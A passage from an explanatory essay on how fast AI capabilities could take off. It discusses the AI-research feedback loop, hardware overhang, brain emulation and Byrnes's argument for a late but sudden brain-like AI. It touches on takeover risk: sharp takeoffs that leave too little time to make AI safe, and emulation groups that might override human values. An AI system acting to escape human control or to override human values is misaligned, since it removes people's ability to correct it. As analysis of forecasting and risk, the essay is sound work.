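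Nobody has properly measured the second quantity, which is how much more productive research becomes with each additional index point. Given the other two quantities, it has to be at least about 15% for the condition to hold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so the condition would hold if Anthropic's research became 15% more productive when it switched from 4.7 to 4.8.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual gain by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and which scores 16 points lower. At that time, AI had no clear effect on programmers' productivity. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that a recent Claude model made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely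 too high.

If each point raises research productivity by 9%, a doubling of software efficiency adds 4.5 points and makes research about 1.5 times as productive. But with r = 1, the next doubling requires twice as much cumulative research, so each doubling takes longer than the last unless the company also adds people or computers. With these figures, r would have to be about 1.8 for the loop to sustain itself. If the true gain in productivity was twofold rather than fourfold, r would have to be about 3.6.

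Published estimates of r don't settle whether it is that high:

| Basis of the estimate | r |
|---|---|
| The chess program Stockfish (Epoch AI) | about 0.8 |
| Software efficiency and research inputs both triple every year (Cunningham and colleagues) | 1 |
| AI software once AI does all the research (Forethought) | 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Software efficiency grows tenfold a year, while research inputs triple | 2.1 |

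The first estimate comes from *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of ways to measure the production of ideas. Chess programs are useful for this because developers test every change over thousands of games. But Stockfish, a chess program, is a small volunteer project, and Epoch's estimates for some other fields, such as computer vision, were above 1 and less certain.

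Davidson and Houlden (2025) of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, used the third in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They assume that AI has already replaced human researchers, so in their model r only has to exceed 1. They gave about a 60% chance that such a takeoff would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years. Their range for r rests partly on judgement, and it is wide enough to include both an acceleration that soon dies out and a very rapid takeoff.

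The last row recalculates the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues using a newer figure from Epoch, which they mention. Epoch estimates that software efficiency grows tenfold a year, counting every stage of development. Tenfold growth from a tripling of inputs gives an r of 2.1, which together with the fourfold productivity gain would put the loop above the threshold. So their conclusion that AI progress isn't yet self-sustaining depends on which published growth rate one uses. The lower estimate of r and the probably inflated productivity figure bias the result in opposite directions, and it is hard to say which error is larger.

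Even below the threshold, the loop can speed up software progress a lot. Let L be the product of the three quantities. If outside inputs keep growing at the same rate, software progress in the model eventually settles at 1/(1 − L) times the rate it would have had without AI's help. The rate doubles with L = 0.5 and triples with L = 0.67. (Cunningham and colleagues don't make this calculation.) One might therefore see about the doubling that METR found at Anthropic well before the loop could sustain itself. METR's figure covers capability as a whole, and training compute hadn't grown faster, so software progress alone must have sped up by more than a factor of two, though even that would not require an L of 1.

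L is probably rising. The 9% is an average since early 2025, and AI seems to have helped much more towards the end of that period. In METR's polls, staff reported twice as much gain from the newest internal model as they had from Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If the newer model scored less than about 4.5 points higher than Mythos 5, those answers would imply a gain above the threshold. METR had good reasons not to trust the answers, but someone still needs to make this comparison with better data, because it shows how much one more point adds now rather than the average for the last sixteen.

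### What could weaken the loop

Even a loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of the process until another part becomes the main constraint. In one example, the computation a system needs is the sum of two components, and AI can reduce only one of them. If the two start out equal, AI can at most double the overall efficiency. Some parts also have little room to improve. A kernel that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can become at most twice as fast. AlphaEvolve's successes with kernels and scheduling are probably of this type, and would be weak evidence of how far software progress can go in total.

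Compute for experiments could become the next constraint. Cunningham and colleagues cite a figure that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research compute in 2024 for final training runs and most of the rest for experiments. How much a shortage of chips would slow research depends on whether good ideas can replace experiments. Two economists tried to estimate this from companies' spending, but their results were inconclusive. Some algorithmic improvements may also appear only at a larger scale. If so, slower growth in training compute would also slow software progress.

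Money can loosen these constraints, since better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data. This is another feedback loop, but a slower one, because companies have to build data centres and find the power for them. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck large enough to stop further progress at Anthropic in the next twelve months. But it said it had no confidence in this conclusion, and that its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

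The loop might also accelerate only some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter for most other work. AI could improve rapidly at programming, mathematics and optimisation, where it can check its own answers, and much more slowly at tasks that have no quick test. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

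A narrow acceleration would be compatible with a weaker version of the slowdown hypothesis. Plebe and Perconti were wrong to expect that machines able to design algorithms were still far off. But social understanding and practical judgement are hard to score automatically, and progress on them might continue at roughly the old rate while AI research sped up. However, Cunningham and colleagues mention that a narrow system being optimized for higher benchmark scores might discover a method that learns from far fewer examples. Such a method could improve many of the remaining abilities at once, including ones that have no test.

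## Whether a late arrival would mean a slower takeoff

If some human abilities take decades to automate, computers will presumably keep improving in the meantime. A long delay could then end in a faster takeoff than early success would have caused, because the finished software would have far more hardware to run on.

### The hardware overhang

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) began with a forecast by several AI researchers that human-level AI would probably arrive before 2060. They expected computers to exceed the processing power of the human brain within a few decades, and cheap processing power to lead to human-level software within about twenty years after that. Critics usually object that people could have good hardware and still not know how to write the software.

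Sandberg (2010), who summarizes the argument in *Why early singularities are softer*, takes this objection seriously. Hardware capacity had grown about a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science about twentyfold, but AI had not improved nearly as much. He suggests that progress may depend on rare insights and on experiments that people have to do one after another. In that case, 10,000 people working for one year probably couldn't beat 1,000 people working for ten.

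The speed of the takeoff depends on whether hardware or software arrives last. If hardware arrives last, the first human-level AI will appear as soon as someone can afford to run it, probably on one of the largest supercomputers of the day. Little computing power will be left for more copies, and growth will at first be about as fast as hardware improves. If software arrives last, hardware will have passed the necessary level years earlier and kept improving. The new AI will then have a hardware overhang, which is existing computing power that it can use immediately.

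Sandberg concludes that an optimist about software should expect an early takeoff that starts gradually, and a pessimist should expect a late, very sharp one. He finds it hard to argue coherently for a takeoff that is both late and smooth. Plebe and Perconti are pessimists about software, so by Sandberg's reasoning they should expect a sharp takeoff, which makes the slowdown hypothesis less reassuring.

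Suppose a human-like mind costs a million dollars a year to run when hardware first becomes good enough, and computing power per dollar doubles every two years. If the software arrives 15 years late, a million dollars a year will pay for about 180 copies (2^(15/2)). The table gives the number of copies for other delays and for slower hardware progress.

| Delay | Doubling every two years | Doubling every three years |
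|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 6 | 3 |
| 10 years | 32 | 10 |
| 15 years | 180 | 32 |
| 30 years | 33,000 | 1,000 |

But the delay doesn't make any level of AI arrive sooner. If the software had arrived on time, a million dollars would still have been enough to run 180 copies in year 15, but people would have watched the number double every two years. After a delay, it goes from none to 180 immediately. Sandberg considers a sharp takeoff dangerous because societies would be unprepared and developers would have little time to make the AI safe.

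The serial bottleneck is a weak point in his argument. If ten times as many human researchers can't do the work ten times as fast, then 180 copies of a human-like researcher can't speed it up in proportion to their number either. The overhang guarantees a sudden supply of labour, but whether that labour soon produces something far more intelligent depends on the returns to research effort. Whatever delayed the first human-like AI may also delay its successor.

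The early scenario has also changed since 2010, when Sandberg assumed that an AI at the limit of affordable hardware would need nearly all of it just to run. Today's language models need much more hardware to train than to run a single copy. Training a model on a token takes roughly three times as much computation as running it on one, so the computers that trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens could have run it on about 45 trillion in the same time. That is several hundred thousand times as much text as a child hears or reads by adolescence. The real figure is lower because generating text uses chips less efficiently than training does, but there would now be enough hardware to run many copies of an AI even if it arrived as early as hardware allows.

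Deep learning is probably the closest thing to a historical test. Researchers had known its main training method since the 1980s, but they didn't see until 2012 how much they could gain by applying it to large networks. According to CSET, one of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times as much computing as the 2012 network. Doubling every two years would have provided only a 16-fold increase, and most of the rest came from using more chips for longer. AI improved quickly as a result, but the process took eight years, partly because developers had to find the money and learn to train one network on thousands of chips before they could make much use of the available hardware.

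### What a mind in software could do at once

Salamon (2011) gives four reasons why AI design might progress rapidly after the first human-level AI. Two are that developers could easily copy a software mind and could speed it up by moving it to faster hardware, whereas a brain runs at a fixed rate. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon developed the list in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), a chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses*. They note that nerve fibres carry signals at about 75 metres per second at most, and that neurons fire too slowly for the brain to quickly do any calculation that takes more than about a hundred steps in sequence.

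A hardware overhang of 180 could be used to run 180 minds at normal speed or, if the computation can be made fast enough, one mind that does a year's thinking in two days. The single fast mind is more useful if research depends on long chains of insight, because each step has to wait for the one before, while the copies are better if it depends on trying many independent ideas, though neither approach makes a slow experiment finish sooner.

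A copy of a trained software mind also has its skills from the start, whereas every human surgeon has to train for many years. Sharing what different copies learn later is harder. Developers already combine the adjustments that many copies of a neural network make during training, but they do it at every step, before the copies diverge. Once two copies have learned separately for a long time, averaging their connection strengths can destroy the skills of both. They could still teach each other in words, as people do.

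An economic formula gives some idea of how much extra researchers are worth when they share a fixed supply of computing power for experiments. Let L be the research workforce as a multiple of its present size. If labour and computing power have equal weight, research speeds up by a factor of:

(½Lᵖ + ½)^(1/ρ), with ρ in place of p in the exponent of L

The number ρ describes how easily one ingredient can replace the other, and a negative value means that a shortage of either holds research back. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* reports that with ρ = −0.2, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. If the two ingredients have equal weight, the limit is 32-fold, and a workforce 180 times as large would speed up research about sevenfold. That would still be a very large speed-up,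 but the true value of ρ is uncertain.

The copies would also have to work together. Shulman (2010) argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganism* that competition would favour groups of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. Such groups could coordinate better than people do. Shulman thinks this might help solve global coordination problems, but might also increase the risk that the groups override human values.

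### Emulation without understanding

Whole brain emulation could make minds faster and more numerous without making them think better, which is harder. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

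An emulation could lead to the first two with little understanding of how people think. Bostrom explains that its builders would need to know how the brain's basic elements work, but not how they add up to a mind. They would scan a brain, turn the scan into a model, and run it. With enough hardware, they could then run the model faster or make more copies of it.

Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes loading a brain into a computer and then enhancing the resulting processes. Understanding becomes important at the second step. Randal Koene, in *Embracing Competitive Balance*, argues for emulation as a way for minds to survive in a competitive world. In an abstract of that chapter, he expects some thinking entities to learn to modify their own reward mechanisms as they get new information. An emulation that tried this would be changing the mind itself, and it couldn't work out from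 a faithful copy of the wiring which changes were improvements.

Researchers could change a copy of an emulation, test it, and restore the original if the change did harm. Nobody can do this with a living brain, though it might be wrong to do it to a conscious emulation. They could also record every simulated neuron. But Jonas and Kording had equally complete access to the microprocessor they studied, and the standard methods of neuroscience still failed to explain it. Emulated neuroscientists would do this work faster, but they wouldn't necessarily have better ideas.

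Sandberg points out that emulations can have a hardware overhang too, if scanning and computing power are ready before neuroscience is. But some delays in neuroscience would use up the spare hardware. In their 2008 roadmap for emulation, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that simulating a brain as a network of firing neurons would take about 10¹⁸ operations a second, and simulating the electrical behaviour within each neuron would take about 10²².

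If neuroscientists discovered that the extra detail was necessary, an emulation would need 10,000 times as much computing power. At one doubling every two years, hardware would take about 27 years to make up the difference, so a 15-year wait would leave no overhang. The branching that Plebe and Perconti describe can therefore postpone emulation in two ways with opposite effects on takeoff. Extra work on theory increases the overhang by giving hardware time to improve, while extra detail in the model reduces it by raising the computing power required.

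### Byrnes's late but sudden takeoff

Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) presents the most extreme recent version of the view that AI could arrive late and then take off fast. Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, thinks language models will never become superintelligent. He expects a different kind of AI, based on the learning algorithm of the human cortex (the brain's folded outer layer), probably in 5 to 25 years.

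He agrees with Plebe and Perconti that progress on the brain has been slow. Dozens of theories of how the cortex works contradict one another, and decades of research and billions of dollars haven't settled which is right. But he thinks researchers are looking for something fairly simple. In his view, the cortex more or less runs a single learning algorithm, which starts from random connections and uses the same circuit repeated about 100 million times. People invented farming, science and rockets with this one brain design, without evolving a new component for each.

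Once researchers find this algorithm, Byrnes expects them to need very little else. He guesses that a single consumer graphics card could train and run a human-level AI, using less than a thousandth of the computing that went into GPT-4. Getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence might take zero to 30 person-years of research, over at most two years. Small details wouldn't delay researchers for long, because neuroscientists have already published about 100,000 papers on them, a body of work he calls a "neuroscience overhang". None of this requires AI to improve itself, although self-improvement might shorten the takeoff a little.

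GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so a thousandth of that is 2 × 10²². *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* estimates that a brain performs between 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations in 30 years. If so, Byrnes's algorithm would have to learn with at most a fifth of the computation a person uses. But his argument would hold even if a graphics card weren't enough. A commenter under the essay put a human lifetime at about 3 × 10²³ operations, which cost roughly $200,000 in 2025 and should cost $30,000 in 2030. Either way, the hardware overhang for a brain-like algorithm would already exist.

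One objection is that someone should have found the algorithm by now. In an earlier essay, *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, Byrnes considers a DeepMind system that used about 10²³ operations in 2019 without becoming anything like a person. He replies that deep neural networks use a fundamentally different algorithm, so their results don't show what a brain-like one could do with the same computing power. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, in contrast, uses similar numbers to argue that networks trained with about as much computation as a brain performs in a human lifetime already have much, though not all, of human intelligence. If so, an undiscovered algorithm would have much less to add.

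### How uniform the cortex is

Some experiments support the idea of a common algorithm. In 2000 Mriganka Sur's group at MIT reported redirecting signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally processes sound. Cells there came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do, and the ferrets responded to light that reached only this pathway as though they saw it. But the cells were arranged by angle in a less orderly way than in a normal visual cortex, so the two regions weren't entirely interchangeable.

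Cortical areas also seem to be specialised. In 2018 Bosiljka Tasic and colleagues at the Allen Institute compared gene activity in nearly 24,000 cells from a visual and a motor area of the mouse cortex. The two areas shared almost all their types of inhibitory neuron, but most types of excitatory neuron appeared in only one of them. Different cells can still carry out the same algorithm with different settings, and the shared wiring logic of the 16 motor subregions suggests something like this. So the cortex seems to have a common plan with many local adjustments, but nobody knows how much the adjustments contribute.

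The rest of the brain may be a bigger problem for Byrnes's argument. A commenter on *Foom and Doom 1* who had modelled the basal ganglia, structures beneath the cortex that help to select actions, thought that language models already do roughly what the cortex does. In this view, they lack an equivalent of the deeper structures, which developers could add to existing models. This is only an informal opinion, but it shows that someone can accept that the cortex is simple and still expect gradual progress.

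A simple core can also take a long time to perfect. Another commenter estimated that a 30-page guide could convey much of the core of modern language models, yet the models took many years of research to reach their present level. If Byrnes is right about the cortex, the slowdown model would need a β well above 1, because the first component would matter far more than all the later ones. The slow history of neuroscience doesn't rule this out, since a search for one elusive idea can look the same as an endless search.

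### Weaker systems first

The main argument for a gradual takeoff is that people usually build a bad version of a technology before a good one. The first brain-like AI might need a thousand times as much computing power as the brain to match top experts. The commenter who mentioned the 30-page guide expects that, in that case, someone would automate much of AI research on a large cluster more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a graphics card. Developers might also combine the new algorithm with language models, so its benefits would arrive gradually.

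A second commenter adds an argument from evolution. Natural selection works by small steps and keeps only what is useful at the time, so if the brain's algorithm consists of, say, 20 innovations, each must have helped an animal that lacked the later ones. Engineers who had found only some of them should then have a working system, though perhaps an expensive or not very intelligent one.

This is a good argument about evolution, but engineers don't have to follow the same order. A third commenter compares them to people copying a modern steam engine. Inventors developed it from cruder engines that worked, but someone who copies it piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Byrnes likewise expects a partial copy of the brain to be unimpressive.

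Byrnes counts his two years from when brain-like AI does something impressive that language models can't. That moment comes later as language models improve, so the takeoff looks abrupt partly because of when he starts counting. He also pictures a world much like today's, which assumes that language models remain research tools comparable to search engines. METR's finding that AI has contributed to a roughly twofold acceleration at Anthropic casts doubt on that assumption, but not on the assumption that a better algorithm exists.

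Byrnes compares brain-like AI to AlphaZero, which took a lot of work to bring up to the level of a skilled player and very little to take beyond it. From data on AlphaGo Zero's training, the first commenter estimates that going from skilled human to strongly superhuman play in Go takes about 30 to 300 times as much computing. Progress would be gradual if developers had to wait for hardware to improve, but a 15-year delay produces a 180-fold overhang, which could cover most or all of that increase at once. Other skills may not resemble Go, where a program can generate unlimited practice games.

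### When a delay speeds up takeoff and when it slows it down

A late and smooth takeoff is more coherent than Sandberg suggests if AI has no single missing piece. Suppose a mind has ten components, nine of which match the reference performance while the tenth is at 0.1 of it. If abilities add up, the system has 91% of the total, and completing the last component changes little. If they multiply, because every task requires all ten, the system performs at 10% and becomes ten times as capable when the last component is finished. Branching delays AI in both cases, but it sets up a sudden jump only if abilities multiply.

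The table compares the effect of different kinds of delay with what would have happened if AI had arrived early.

| Reason for the delay | Spare hardware on arrival | Effect on takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| One missing insight, with little of use before it | Large | Faster |
| Many components that are useful only together | Large | Faster |
| Many components that are each useful alone | Earlier systems already use much of it | Slower |
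| A mind needs more computing than expected | Small | Slower |
| Hardware stops improving as well | No larger than without the delay | About the same |

These effects concern the first jump after human-like AI arrives. If each later improvement needs an insight as rare as the one whose rarity caused the delay, progress could still be slow for a long time after the burst of new labour.

Plebe and Perconti's account fits the third row best, since they describe researchers discovering components one at a time and starting to simulate each almost immediately. AI since 2012 has also mostly developed through systems that were useful before they were complete. But if someone found a much better algorithm, the owners of data centres built for language models could switch to running it fairly quickly. Gradual progress with one kind of AI could therefore create the hardware overhang that makes the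 next kind arrive abruptly.
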